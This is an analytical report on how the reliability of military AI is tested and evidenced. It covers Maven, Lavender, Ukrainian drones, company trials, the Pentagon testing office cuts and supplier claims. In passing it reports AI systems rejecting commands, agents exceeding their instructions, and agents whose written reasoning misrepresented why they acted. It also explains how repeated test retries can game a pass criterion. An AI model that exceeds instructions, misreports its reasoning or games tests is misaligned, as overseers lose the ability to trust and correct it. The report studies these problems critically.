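Civilian deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the higher rate accounts for only about 19 of the 54 additional deaths. The share of strikes that harmed civilians rose from roughly 9 in 64 to about 31 in 153, but a gap this large would occur by chance about one time in four if the underlying risk had not changed.

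The rules for strikes also loosened shortly before Maven arrived, when President Trump declared part of Somalia an area of active hostilities. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes involved AI, so the "after" column combines strikes that used Maven with strikes that did not. If Maven assisted only one strike in ten, even a large effect on those strikes would hardly show in the total.

*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) presents the analysis for Airwars under a headline about increased civilian harm and a subheading saying that it found no evidence that the technology had reduced harm. The evidence supports the subheading and counts against the claim that image recognition made those strikes safer, but it cannot show that the technology made them more dangerous.

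Shabibi also describes a case from the 2019 raid in Syria on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State. Maven's image recognition detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Its surviving occupant, Barakat, says it was carrying three farm workers home from an olive press. Two of them died and he lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. If he is right, the episode would count as a success in a recognition test, because Maven correctly detected a vehicle, but as a wrongful attack in a record of outcomes.

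Comparisons like the one in Somalia will become harder because no similar headquarters remains without Maven. All US combatant commands now use it, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026). The Pentagon could have learned a great deal by giving Maven to some commands a year before the others and recording the same outcomes in both groups.

### Lavender's 90 percent in Gaza

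One system, the Israeli program Lavender, has a published accuracy figure from a war. It used patterns in data about people in Gaza to assign them a likelihood of belonging to an armed group. Lavender is an older kind of machine learning, not a language-model agent, and it scored people instead of recognising objects in pictures. The journalist Yuval Abraham revealed the program in the Israeli magazine +972, drawing on six Israeli intelligence officers. His article, *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), reports that it marked tens of thousands of people as suspects for assassination.

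According to the text of Abraham's article reposted by iSideWith, about two weeks into the war intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had selected. They found that it had correctly identified the person's affiliation with Hamas in 90 percent of cases, and the army then approved sweeping use of its lists.

A random sample is the right method, and several hundred cases are enough for a fairly exact estimate. If 270 out of 300 were correct, the margin of error would be about three percentage points either way. Because the staff sampled people whom Lavender had marked, the 90 percent figure measures precision, the share of marked people who were marked correctly. At that rate, about 1,000 of every 10,000 people on such a list would be there wrongly. It is unknown how many actual fighters the program missed.

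The staff's definition of a correct result matters more than the margin of error. According to Abraham's sources, as quoted by Longreads (2024), the program was known to mark people with only a loose connection to militant groups. Hamas also governed Gaza and employed civilians, so "affiliated with Hamas" is a much broader category than "fighter", and a broad definition would raise the accuracy score. It is unclear from Abraham's account whether the checkers had independent evidence or used the same data as Lavender. If they used the same data, a misleading phone record could have caused the same error in both Lavender's output and the check.

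The figure also applies only to the list at the time of the check. Lavender gave people scores, and an army that wants more targets can lower the score it requires. If 90 percent of the first 10,000 people were correctly marked, and a lower threshold added another 10,000 of whom 70 percent were, precision over the whole list would fall to 80 percent. The army's approval would still be based on the original sample.

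Even when the army has identified the right person, a strike can miss him if he is not in the building when the bomb lands. The accuracy figure for identification also does not count relatives or neighbours who die with him. If the army had the right person 90 percent of the time and the right place 80 percent of the time, and these errors were unrelated, only 72 percent of strikes would hit the intended person.

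Human reviewers were supposed to catch the errors, but one officer told Abraham that he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to make sure that it was a man. At that speed, one officer could approve 1,000 targets in under six hours. This check would catch few mistakes because it would miss men who were wrongly marked. For example, if 100 of the 1,000 people were wrongly marked and 20 of those were women, the check would remove the 20 women and leave 80 errors among 980 targets, or about 8 percent.

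The Israeli military rejects much of this account. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024), it says the computer's data are only advisory and humans make the key decisions. It also denies using AI to identify terrorists, according to Sumability's *Questions Raised Over Israel's Use of AI in Gaza Bombing Campaign*, and says it reviews targets carefully before striking. The Royal United Services Institute's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* points out that outsiders cannot fully verify the claims without access to the systems, but concludes that the evidence suggests Israel used AI more for speed than for accuracy. The account's sources are anonymous, but they described a specific test and routine, which the army could refute by publishing its review logs and the criteria for the sample.

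### Drone hit rates in Ukraine

Ukraine has probably produced more data on drone strikes than any other war, but published hit rates differ enormously because people count different things. The usual weapon is a small first-person-view drone, which a pilot steers into the target using its camera. The pilot's link to the drone often fails in the last few hundred metres because of jamming or because the drone drops below the horizon. In the most common form of machine guidance, the pilot marks a target on the screen, and image tracking and flight software, which do not involve a language model, then steer the drone in without the link.

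The best-documented figures for manually controlled drones come from people who used them. Jakub Jajcay, a former Slovak officer who served in a Ukrainian drone team, wrote in a 2025 essay for War on the Rocks that 43 percent of his unit's sorties hit the intended target. When he included missions the team had to turn down because of weather, technical faults or interference, the rate fell to 20 to 30 percent. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute estimated the same year that 60 to 80 percent of Ukrainian first-person-view drones fail to reach their target, depending on the crew and the part of the front.

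The most quoted figure for machine guidance comes from Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, who wrote in 2025 that autonomous navigation raises the success rate from 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent. Her study relied heavily on interviews with people in the Ukrainian armed forces, government and industry, and the figure does not come from a published trial. Some companies that make guidance modules also advertise severalfold gains.

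A simple calculation gives reason to doubt that guidance alone could do this. A strike succeeds only if every stage succeeds, and guidance mainly improves one stage. The rates below are invented for illustration.

| Stage | Manual control | With machine guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Drone launches and flies properly | 90% | 90% |
| Link holds until the drone is near | 70% | 70% |
| Pilot finds the target | 80% | 80% |
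| Drone completes the final approach | 50% | 95% |
| Warhead detonates | 90% | 90% |
| All stages | 23% | 43% |

Even a perfect final approach would raise the total to only 45 percent. But if a developer counted only the drones that had found their target, the success rate for the same guided drones would be 86 percent. The higher figures from Ukraine may be accurate counts of this narrower kind. They may also come from more capable drones that navigate without a link for most of the flight, or from better crews, who tend to receive new equipment first. Camouflage would lower the rate further. Ihor Matviyuk says it defeats automatic targeting more than half of the time.

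A brigade could separate these explanations by assigning guided and ordinary drones to missions at random and counting every mission, including failed launches. About 100 missions with each type of drone would usually be enough to distinguish a 40 percent success rate from a 60 percent one. Ukrainian units fly that many very quickly and already record video of most attacks. No such comparison appears to be public, perhaps because a reliable hit rate would also be valuable to Russia.

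### Company systems in trials

In a trial, unlike in a battle, the organisers know how many systems took part and what each was supposed to do, but the public seldom sees this information. People usually hear about a trial because a company advertises a success or a journalist learns of a failure, and neither source gives a representative sample.

The best-known failures involve Anduril, an American maker of autonomous weapons. In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that more than a dozen drone boats running the company's software had rejected commands and idled during a US Navy exercise off California that May. Sailors reportedly warned of safety violations and a possible loss of life. The newspaper also reported engine damage to Anduril's Fury jet during a ground test, and a 22-acre fire in Oregon after a test of a system that intercepts drones. It reported that soldiers in Ukraine's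 security service stopped using Anduril's Altius attack drones in 2024 after finding that they crashed and missed their targets.

Anduril replied that such problems are typical of weapons development, that its engineers were making progress, and that the incidents did not point to fundamental flaws. This answer is reasonable for the tests, since a development programme that records no faults may be testing too gently. It is weaker for Altius, which soldiers had received for use in combat.

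The incidents also involve different kinds of failure. The engine damage is not evidence about flight autonomy. The boат incident is more informative because the boats' control software was at issue. Stopping is often the safest response to a confusing command, but a dozen stationary boats can endanger other vessels and will not complete a mission. If one bad command stopped them all, that counts as a single failure, but it is the kind that matters most for a swarm, whose value depends on the boats not all failing together. The best evidence for Anduril's side would be a repeat of the exercise with the corrected software and a published count of the boats that finished.

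The German company Helsing faced similar reports about its HX-2, an attack drone that uses image recognition and onboard navigation to keep working under jamming. Bloomberg reported in early 2026 that Ukrainian troops had trouble launching the drone at the front and that Kyiv did not plan further orders for the time being. Helsing disputed this account of the drone's performance. A failed launch counts as a failure of the deployed system, but it provides no evidence about the image recognition because the drone never reached the stage of using it to find a target. A useful record would show how many drones crews tried to launch, how many flew, how many found a target and how many hit it.

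The X-62A flights are a better model of how to run a trial. The X-62A is a modified F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School and DARPA used to test flight autonomy. Its software used neural networks trained to dogfight in simulation, and no language model. According to DARPA, the team made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023 and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software during that period. In September 2023 the aircraft flew the first dogfights between an AI-controlled jet and a crewed F-16. The pilots began with defensive set-ups and progressed to head-on passes, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour.

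The X-62A team had criteria for failure before takeoff, because pilots in training already follow written rules on matters such as minimum distance. Safety pilots on board could switch the AI off. DARPA reported that they never needed to during the dogfights and that the AI did not break the training rules. This is good evidence that a learning system can fly a dangerous manoeuvre within set limits, at least under these conditions.

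The 21 flights in DARPA's AI dogfighting tests are weak evidence of a low failure rate. Even if all of them had passed without an intervention, the failure rate could still be as high as 13 percent per flight at 95 percent confidence. The real uncertainty is greater because the team kept changing the software, and the last version flew only some of the flights. DARPA also did not disclose which side won the dogfights, so the published record covers how safely the AI flew but not how well it fought.

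## Who tests, and how independent they are

DARPA decided which results of the X-62A flights to publish, and the Pentagon and Palantir do the same for Maven. Organizations that control publication often have a stake in the results. A developer has good reason to find faults early, but less reason to disclose the remaining ones when a contract is at stake. The office buying the system has promised it by a certain date, which it may miss if a serious fault turns up in the last month. An outside tester loses credibility by missing a fault but isn't harmed by a delay, so it may demand more testing than the risk justifies.

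A developer's incentives can distort test results even if nobody lies. Suppose an agent fails 10 percent of its runs, and a test requires 20 runs in a row without a failure. The agent has about a 12 percent chance of passing (0.9^20). If the developer makes a small, useless change after each failed test and tries again, the agent has a 73 percent chance of passing at least once in ten tests. The developer can then truthfully report 20 clean runs of the latest version. An outside tester can prevent this by fixing the number of tests in advance and reporting all of them.

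Independent testing also has drawbacks. The developer's engineers know where the system is weak and have all of its logs, so they may find in a day a fault that an outsider would miss in two weeks. An outsider who depends on the supplier for scenarios and data has little independence in practice.

### Who does what in the United States

| Organisation | Role in testing | Answers to |
|---|---|---|
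| Suppliers | Test their own products before delivery | Owners and customers |
| Military services | Run developmental tests, and operational tests through separate organisations | Service leaders |
| Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) | Leads AI adoption and oversees policy on responsible use | Under Secretary for Research and Engineering |
| Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) | Oversees operational tests of major programmes | The Secretary and Congress |

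DOT&E is the most independent of these. Congress created the office in 1983, according to MeriTalk's *DoD Downsizing Operational Test and Evaluation Office*. Its director must report to Congress every year, which makes it harder for a service to hide a bad result. But the office concentrates on large programmes. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) lists ten department-wide programmes, including the F-35 fighter and a detector for biological weapons, but not Maven.

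The CDAO has to both promote AI and oversee it. According to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report from Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office, the CDAO used to report to the Deputy Secretary of Defense. In August 2025 the department moved it under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, who now also receives monthly reports on how fast AI projects are moving and runs a board that can waive rules that slow them down. Having one official weigh safety concerns against deadlines could settle disputes quickly, but it also means that CDAO employees have to report problems with an agent to the official responsible for the schedule.

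### The cut to the operational test office

On 27 May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to shrink to 30 civilians and 15 military personnel. The Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) justifies the cuts with an internal review that found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons to troops. Hegseth put the office's senior leaders on leave, ended its contractor support within seven days and estimated the savings at more than $300 million a year. The memo does not explain how the review decided which functions were redundant.

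The office had 94 staff before the order, 82 of them civilians, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). A reduction to 45 is a cut of 52 percent. Those 49 posts would each have to cost over $6 million a year to account for the savings, so most of the money must have gone on contractors and other spending. This probably explains why the office's last two directors before the cut, Schmidt and Guertin, put the loss of resources much higher, at 80 percent, in *The Pentagon's Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma* (2025).

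Carroll Quade, whom Hegseth appointed to perform the director's duties, wrote in the annual report that the office had "maintained its objectivity and independence". The office still reports to Congress, so the legal basis for its independence has not changed. But a director who is free to criticise a programme may still have to rely on the developer's data if the office has too few staff to send anyone to the test range.

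Quade's plans would make the office rely more on such data. He wants its assessments to draw on contractors' own tests, and he wants to "greatly reduce, if not eliminate" the separation between contractor, developmental and operational testing. Operational testers would then see problems earlier and have more data, but pooling the results could be misleading. If an agent succeeds in 95 percent of a contractor's 300 runs on familiar scenarios and in 70 percent of operational testers' 30 runs on unfamiliar ones, the pooled success rate is about 93 percent. That figure hides the lower rate on unfamiliar scenarios, which is the result that matters most to a commander. Reporting the two rates separately would solve the problem.

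In July 2025 the Senate Armed Services Committee directed GAO to review the cut, as Bertuca (2025) reported in *Senate defense committee seeks review of Hegseth's cuts to independent weapons testers*. In October two Democrats, Elizabeth Warren and Donald Norcross, called the cut "dangerous" and wrote that there was no evidence the department had assessed its effects, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Pressed by Democrats Over Cuts to Pentagon Test Office* (2025). The Stimson Center's *Gutting Military Testing Office May Be the Deadliest Move Yet* predicts that faulty weapons will eventually cost far more than the cut saves. This is plausible, since the office's job is to find expensive faults, but it has not been confirmed.

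### The January 2026 strategy

The Department of War (2026) made speed an explicit goal in its AI strategy of 9 January. Hegseth ordered the CDAO to arrange for new commercial models to reach the forces within 30 days of their public release, and made this a "primary procurement criterion". He listed test and evaluation among the "blockers" to eliminate, along with contracting, hiring and the approvals that let software run on military networks. A Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly can waive any requirement not set by statute. In a speech reported in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth said the department would treat such barriers as "operational risks".

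The board can waive only non-statutory rules, which protects the testing of large weapon programmes better than the testing of software agents. US law requires operational testing of major programmes, so the board can't waive it. Most testing requirements for a small planning agent come from department policy, which the board can waive. Some of these rules are probably outdated, and a fast way to drop them would be useful. But the strategy does not require the board to publish its waivers or record the risk it accepted with each one, so outsiders can't tell whether a waiver removed paperwork or a test.

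Meeting the 30-day target also depends on testing capacity. On 1 May 2026 the department raised the number of companies that may supply AI to its most highly classified networks from one to eight, according to Kane and Chaudhry. If each company released three new models a year, the department would have to evaluate 24 a year. At 30 days each, testers would be running about two evaluations at any time, not counting repeat tests of models already in service. Kane and Chaudhry write that the department has not added the staff or test facilities to match.

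The strategy's measures of success could also push offices to move faster. The CDAO must track how quickly projects deploy, rank them by "speed and impact", and use data on usage and mission impact to decide which to fund. The strategy doesn't define mission impact, which could include error rates. If a project manager spends an extra month looking for faults, the next monthly report will show the delay, but the benefit of catching a fault before it reaches a unit may not be recorded anywhere.

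### The June memorandum and the defence acts

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, calls for both speed and assurance. Its four pillars are adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability. It requires AI systems for national security to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". Its standard for robustness is demanding because it includes performance outside the intended operating conditions.

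The memorandum gave the Pentagon until 3 September to update Directive 3000.09, its main policy on autonomous weapons. Officials had the same deadline to plan an AI test range, if Congress funds one. The Pentagon, acting through the director of the National Security Agency, and the Director of National Intelligence had until 3 October to submit standard methods for testing AI. White House officials review the methods before any are published, and some may remain classified, so the agencies may have met the deadline even if no methods have been published.

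Another provision requires agencies to ensure that no company can materially modify an AI system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This would help keep test results valid by preventing a supplier from quietly replacing a tested model, but it does not address changes in an agent's own memory.

NSPM-11 does not say who must apply the test methods to a particular agent, or who can stop an agent that fails. Kane and Chaudhry go a little too far in criticising it for not identifying an office responsible for assurance, since it does assign the test methods to named officials. The memorandum asks only for "rapid onboarding". The one-month target for deploying new models, which they attribute to it, comes from the January strategy.

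Congress had already ordered a department-wide framework for assessing AI models in section 1533 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025. The team that will write the framework was due to be set up by June 2026, and the framework itself is due by June 2027, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, adds that the department must assess its major AI systems by 2028 and that the team ends by 2030. The 30-day target applies in the meantime, so the department could field more than a year's worth of new models before it has a common standard for judging them.

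Section 1533 also puts the CDAO in charge of the team, so the office that leads adoption will lead the assessment too. Other parts of the act make outside scrutiny somewhat easier. Section 1061 increases Congress's oversight of autonomous weapons and lets it see more of the department's legal analysis, and section 6603 directs the intelligence agencies to set testing standards based on risk, according to Lawfare.

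The fiscal 2027 act may go further. The House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA CITI Print* proposes a framework for deploying models rapidly and a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. Congress was still negotiating the final bill in late 2026, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On 'Right To Repair' Reform*.

### What GAO found

GAO's October report is the most complete outside review of how the Pentagon supervises its AI projects. It covers "Responsible AI", the department's approach to making AI safe and trustworthy, which includes testing and monitoring. A 2021 memo set out six tenets for this approach. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that the memo is not a department instruction (KJZZ, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*). Offices can therefore neglect the tenets without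 a waiver.

GAO surveyed ten parts of the department about one AI project each. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) lists them as the five services, US Cyber Command, Special Operations Command and three defence agencies. The projects included automatic target recognition and agentic AI.

| Survey question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Has the team identified risks in operational use? | 6 of 10 had |
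| Do the project's requirements match the tenets? | 4 of 10 said no |
| Will anyone monitor the system continuously after fielding? | 3 of 10 did not know |
| Has the organisation set up oversight bodies, or taken steps to? | 9 of 10 had |
| Would shared resources and practices help? | 6 of 10 said yes |

The six in the first row that reported risks may be in better shape than the other four, because a careful team should find risks. To judge that, a reader would need to know how serious the risks were and whether the teams dealt with them.

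The mismatched requirements are more worrying because testers judge a system against its requirements. If a targeting agent isn't required to record which reports it used, it can pass every test without doing so, and investigators will lack that record after a bad strike. The three "don't know" answers matter because a team that doesn't monitor its system won't notice when its test results no longer apply. Some of the projects were at an early stage, though, and a team still designing its system may reasonably not know who will monitor it in service.

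GAO did not choose the ten projects to represent the 378 AI uses that the department had reported by February 2026, and Bot Mutiny reports that GAO calls the survey "nongeneralizable". Even if GAO had picked the projects at random, three out of ten would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent, or between 25 and 246 projects. Those three answers are still enough to disprove a claim that every AI project has a plan for monitoring. The survey also covers procedures, not how well the agents perform, so a project with poor paperwork might have an excellent agent, or the reverse.

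GAO's other counts do not depend on the sample. The department authorised ten posts for its Responsible AI Division in 2023, including an AI ethicist, and had filled three by February 2026. CDAO officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation. Military Times reports that 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's 2022 responsible AI plan were incomplete in April 2026. The council that coordinates the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, which officials attributed to other priorities. Four parts of the department told GAO they had problems during that gap that the council could have helped with.

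Two comments in the survey show how the shortage can affect testers. The Marine Corps reported that the department's Responsible AI tools were not available on classified systems, where much of the riskiest work is done. The Air Force reported that suppliers' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or characteristics, according to Bot Mutiny. A government tester who doesn't know what data a model was trained on can't easily tell whether that data included the test scenarios.

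The department accepted both of GAO's recommendations, to give the council a charter and to address the staff shortage. A GAO representative told NPR that the department had not carried them out by 22 October, but that was only eight days after publication, too soon to judge the department's intentions. It is more significant that an earlier GAO recommendation, to set a timeline for identifying the department's AI workforce, was still open in September 2025.

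### A common test system

In March 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, asked companies to propose a common system for testing AI. Michael Peck, a Defense News correspondent, describes the request, which the unit made with the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The unit wants the system, which it calls a "harness", to test models and agents from any supplier without giving any supplier a built-in advantage, and to assess new models as companies release them.

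The specification addresses many of the weaknesses in current tests. The harness must compare people alone, AI alone and the two together on the same mission. It must simulate stress and failing networks in a repeatable way, run automated attacks on the AI, and audit agents safely. It must also define what counts as a good score and present results in a form decision-makers can use.

A shared test harness would make independent testing less work. At present, an outside tester who wants to check a supplier's claim may have to rebuild the supplier's test first. With a shared harness, the tester could rerun the same scenarios in days and then change them. But suppliers who can practise on the scenarios will tune their agents to pass them, so somebody other than the suppliers and the programme offices should keep a secret set of scenarios.

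Companies had until 24 March to respond. The request shows what the department thought it lacked in spring 2026, but it doesn't show that the department now has a working harness. Claims that testing keeps pace with new models should rest on results from a working harness.

### Speed and trust

Delay can also lead to deaths, which is the best argument for the department's approach. Suppose a headquarters makes 1,000 decisions a month and gets 5 percent of them wrong. An agent that cut the error rate to 3 percent would prevent 20 errors a month, so during six months of testing the headquarters would make 120 errors that the agent could have prevented. Hegseth also argues in his strategy that opponents are adopting the same technology and that soldiers' feedback, gathered within days, improves a product faster than a long test programme. Even Kane and Chaudhry think many of the barriers he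 removed should have gone long ago.

The calculation changes if the agent might be worse than the staff. If its error rate were 8 percent, six months of early use would add 180 errors. Fielding it at once would then be better than waiting six months only if the department were more than 60 percent sure that the agent was better than the staff. If a one-month test could reliably settle the question, the delay would lead to 20 extra errors if the agent was better and the test would prevent 180 if it was worse. The test would therefore be worth running unless the department was already more than 90 percent sure that the agent was better. These numbers are invented, and in an emergency a commander might reasonably accept worse odds, but the example gives some reason to think that the sensible response to slow testing is usually to speed it up.

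In his best-known statement on the subject, Hegseth told an audience at SpaceX in January that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". It is unclear which kind of alignment he meant. In AI research, the word means that a model does what people intend, but he had just been complaining about committees, so he may have meant agreement among Pentagon offices. Accepting imperfect agreement among offices is much easier to defend than accepting models that don't always do what people intend.

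Schmidt and Guertin reply that cutting tests can slow adoption, because commanders hesitate to rely on a system whose limits they don't know. They call this "the speed of trust". As former directors, they are obviously attached to the office, but they also know its work better than almost anyone, and they do not defend the old methods. They want automated testing and small updates that units can try in a controlled, reversible way, but they object to cutting human testers before reliable automated tools exist to replace them.

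Schmidt and Guertin's argument about hesitation has less support than their argument about capacity. Use of Maven surged during the Iran campaign, although no recent accuracy figures were public. Commanders may have had classified results, or they may have needed a fast tool. Either way, troops at war do not always wait for good test results before using a system. Schmidt and Guertin also mention over-trust, which may be the greater danger.

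### Britain, NATO and China

In November 2024, Britain's Ministry of Defence issued JSP 936, a directive on dependable AI. It requires defence organisations to name a senior officer responsible for AI, and it treats testing as continuing throughout a system's life. This makes clear who is accountable, but the officer belongs to the organisation that wants to use the system. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is outside the defence ministry and has published unflattering results about several companies' agents. Its published tests concern commercial models, so they don't show how a British military agent performs.

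NATO mostly sets common principles, because its members buy and test most of their own equipment. Reliability has been one of its six principles for AI since 2021, and its revised 2024 AI strategy calls for a shared testing network. When NATO bought its own version of Maven in 2025, it emphasised that the purchase had taken only six months, but its announcement gave no error rates.

Much less is publicly known about Chinese practice. In 2024 Sam Bresnick, a researcher at Georgetown University, published a study of several dozen Chinese-language journal articles by defence experts. Many of them worried that military AI was not yet trustworthy and that China's forces lacked good ways to test it. These experts do not set policy, and the articles date from 2022 or earlier. But their concerns cast some doubt on the assertion in NSPM-11 that America's competitors use AI "with little regard for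 appropriate human oversight". If Chinese commanders also hold back systems they don't trust, the United States may have more time for testing than the January strategy assumes.

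## What companies and investors claim, and how the evidence compares

The Pentagon's January strategy assumes that companies already have products worth fielding quickly. Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI developers and builds planning agents for the Pentagon, made that case at length the same month in *The Agentic Revolution in War* (2026). The company describes "mature applied technologies ready for immediate use" and argues that the main remaining obstacles are cultural.

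Scale also describes its two products in the paper as unfinished. Agentic Alerting would sift sensor reports and point other sensors at anything suspicious. Agentic Planning has a prototype called Thunderforge, which lets officers request military simulations in ordinary language. In January, the US commands for the Pacific and Europe were still testing it. Scale concedes that standard measures of AI reliability "remain immature" and that giving commanders justified confidence in an agent is still a research problem.

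The company's sales material leaves out some of these qualifications. In *Securing America's Decision Advantage*, Scale executives Tadross and Jonker (2026) write that the simulations create "living plans" that repair themselves as the battlefield changes. The longer paper says living plans are "not yet a capability". It also sorts AI products into five stages of maturity, including proven systems, which are already in service, and "engineering-gated" ones, which could work with today's models but still need serious engineering and testing. Tadross and Jonker call engineering-gated systems "robust, accredited, and mission-ready", which is close to the paper's definition of a proven system. A buyer who read only the sales post could easily think an unfinished product was ready for use.

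### The main claims and their support

Other companies and investors make claims about use, combat and human control:

- Shyam Sankar, Palantir's technology chief, told a Senate committee in 2023 that the Army's Vantage data platform "supports tens of thousands of users", according to Sankar's written statement.
- Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir who now invests in defence companies, wrote on his blog no later than May 2024 that Palantir's software had given Ukraine "a devastating advantage over Russian forces" (Lonsdale's post does not describe a comparison).
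- Marc Andreessen, whose venture firm has backed Anduril and Shield AI, predicted in a June 2023 essay that AI advisers would greatly reduce deaths in war by helping leaders make better decisions.
- Helsing presented its HX-2 attack drone in December 2024 as immune to electronic warfare.
- Shield AI, an American maker of autonomous aircraft, has publicised a 2024 mission in Ukraine in which its V-BAT drone flew through jamming and located a Russian air-defence launcher.
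- Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, called Agent Network "warfighting AI at operational scale" in June 2026, as MeriTalk reported. He also said it kept human judgement "at the center of every targeting decision".

| Claim | What would have to be true | Public evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ready for immediate use (Scale AI) | The product has passed tests under service conditions | Scale describes its planning product as a prototype under test | Contradicted for that product, as of January 2026 |
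| Faster decisions (Scale AI) | The whole job takes less time, including human checks | DASH and the Iran campaign show faster output | Supported for output, untested for whole decisions |
| Wide use (Sankar, Stanley) | Many people do real work with the system | Large official counts for several tools, none for Agent Network | Supported for some tools, but not a measure of reliability |
| More accurate analysis (Scale AI) | Staffs with agents make fewer errors on the same task | One strong DASH result, with prepared data | Untested outside that experiment |
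| Decisive in combat (Lonsdale) | Units with the software do better than similar units without it | No public comparison | Too vague to test |
| Immune to jamming (Helsing) | Jamming does not lower the success rate | No published trial counts | Untested |
| Human judgement retained (Stanley) | People have the time and information to reject bad targets | No public record of rejections | Untested |
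| Reliable through fast updates (Scale AI, Anduril) | Failure rates fall on scenarios the developer has not seen | No published series of results | Untested |

An untested claim may still be true. Helsing, for example, may have excellent results against jamming that it has not published. But "immune" is a much stronger claim than "resistant", and a few failures caused by jamming would disprove immunity.

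### Speed and accuracy

The claims about speed have the best support, but they usually leave out the time people need to check the output. In DASH 3, people took 19 minutes to produce a plan and the AI took about one. If an officer had needed ten minutes to check the AI's plan, the job would have taken about 11 minutes, which is less than twice as fast.

Tadross and Jonker would remove most of that checking. They argue that a commander who reviews every piece of data "in the loop" creates a fatal bottleneck, and should instead be "on the loop", setting the aims and supervising the agents. This would preserve the speed but weaken the human review that officials like Stanley use to reassure the public, so a supplier can't claim the full benefit of both speed and review for the same decision.

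Scale recognises this conflict between speed and human control where lives are at stake. It expects that targeting individuals, fighting in cities and taking actions that risk escalation will "likely demand direct human decision, even at some cost in tempo". Its position is therefore closer to Stanley's than the slogan "on the loop" suggests. Neither Scale nor Stanley specifies how long a person should have for each decision.

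Scale compares decision advantage to a chess game in which one player makes three moves for each of the opponent's. But chess players can see the whole board, while a headquarters has to wait for new information. If it gets new satellite images every two hours and its agents replan every minute, they will produce 120 plans from each set of images. Faster planning helps most when information arrives faster than people can use it. Scale quotes a good example from Army Secretary Dan Driscoll, a swarm of 1,000 drones that a human brain could not keep up with.

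Scale relies on simulation for accuracy. Its agents would run thousands of simulated battles and give commanders "validated" courses of action. More runs reduce random error, but they can't correct a mistake in the simulator. If a plan succeeds in 70 percent of 10,000 runs, the margin of error is about one percentage point. But if the simulator omits the enemy's ability to jam a data link, the plan's real chance of success might be 45 percent, and another 90,000 runs would narrow the margin of error without correcting the estimate.

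Scale says the Pentagon's simulators are already validated, which helps if planners use them for the situations they were designed for. Specialist analysts run the simulators now, and Scale wants to let ordinary planners run them through an agent. This would save a lot of time, but the specialists also know which questions a simulator can't answer. The agent would need to recognise those questions too and warn the planner.

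Scale is inconsistent about whether an agent's explanation should increase trust in its answer. It lists written reasoning among the features that make Agentic Alerting "a trusted partner", but in a later passage on enemy attacks it warns that "a convincing rationale can mask manipulation or error" and recommends relying on tested behaviour instead. The warning is better supported, because investigators of the 2026 cyber incidents found that agents' written reasoning was a poor guide to why they acted.

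### Use and combat as proof

A product can be very useful in one job without being ready for another. Sankar credited Vantage with saving the Army billions of dollars by helping staff decide which unspent commitments to review first. Accountants could check that claim by counting the money the reviews released. A wrong entry in a list of old invoices takes a clerk some time to correct, but it can usually be corrected. Sankar also said the platform had supported commanders during crises in the Middle East and Europe, but the savings are not evidence of how well it did that.

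Lonsdale's claim about Ukraine is harder to check because he does not say what the advantage was. Scale describes the front lines as "essentially frozen in place" and credits Ukraine's quick adoption of new technology. The front could be static because software saved Ukraine from defeat, or because of artillery, drones and Western aid, with software making little difference. To tell which, an analyst would need to compare units that used the software with similar units that did not.

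Shield AI's more specific example, if accurate, shows that the V-BAT can at least sometimes navigate through jamming and find a valuable target. But one mission is not enough to estimate a success rate, and companies tend to publicise their best missions.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

At least one supplier says that AI is not ready for every military use. On 26 February 2026, two days before the Iran campaign began, Anthropic's chief executive published his reasons for refusing two uses of the company's models. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, wrote that frontier AI systems are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons", meaning weapons that select and attack targets with no person involved. He supported partially autonomous weapons like those used in Ukraine, and accepted that fully autonomous ones may one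 day be critical for defence. He refused the other use, mass surveillance of Americans, mainly because he saw it as a threat to their rights.

Amodei's claim needs the same scrutiny as a sales claim. He gave no failure rate and did not say what rate would be acceptable. The public evidence mostly supports him, since in tests the strongest agents still give different results from run to run and sometimes exceed their instructions. However, none of those tests had a language model choose and strike real targets, so his claim is plausible but nobody has publicly tested it directly. It also doesn't cover older autonomy software, such as the Patriot's, which contains no language model.

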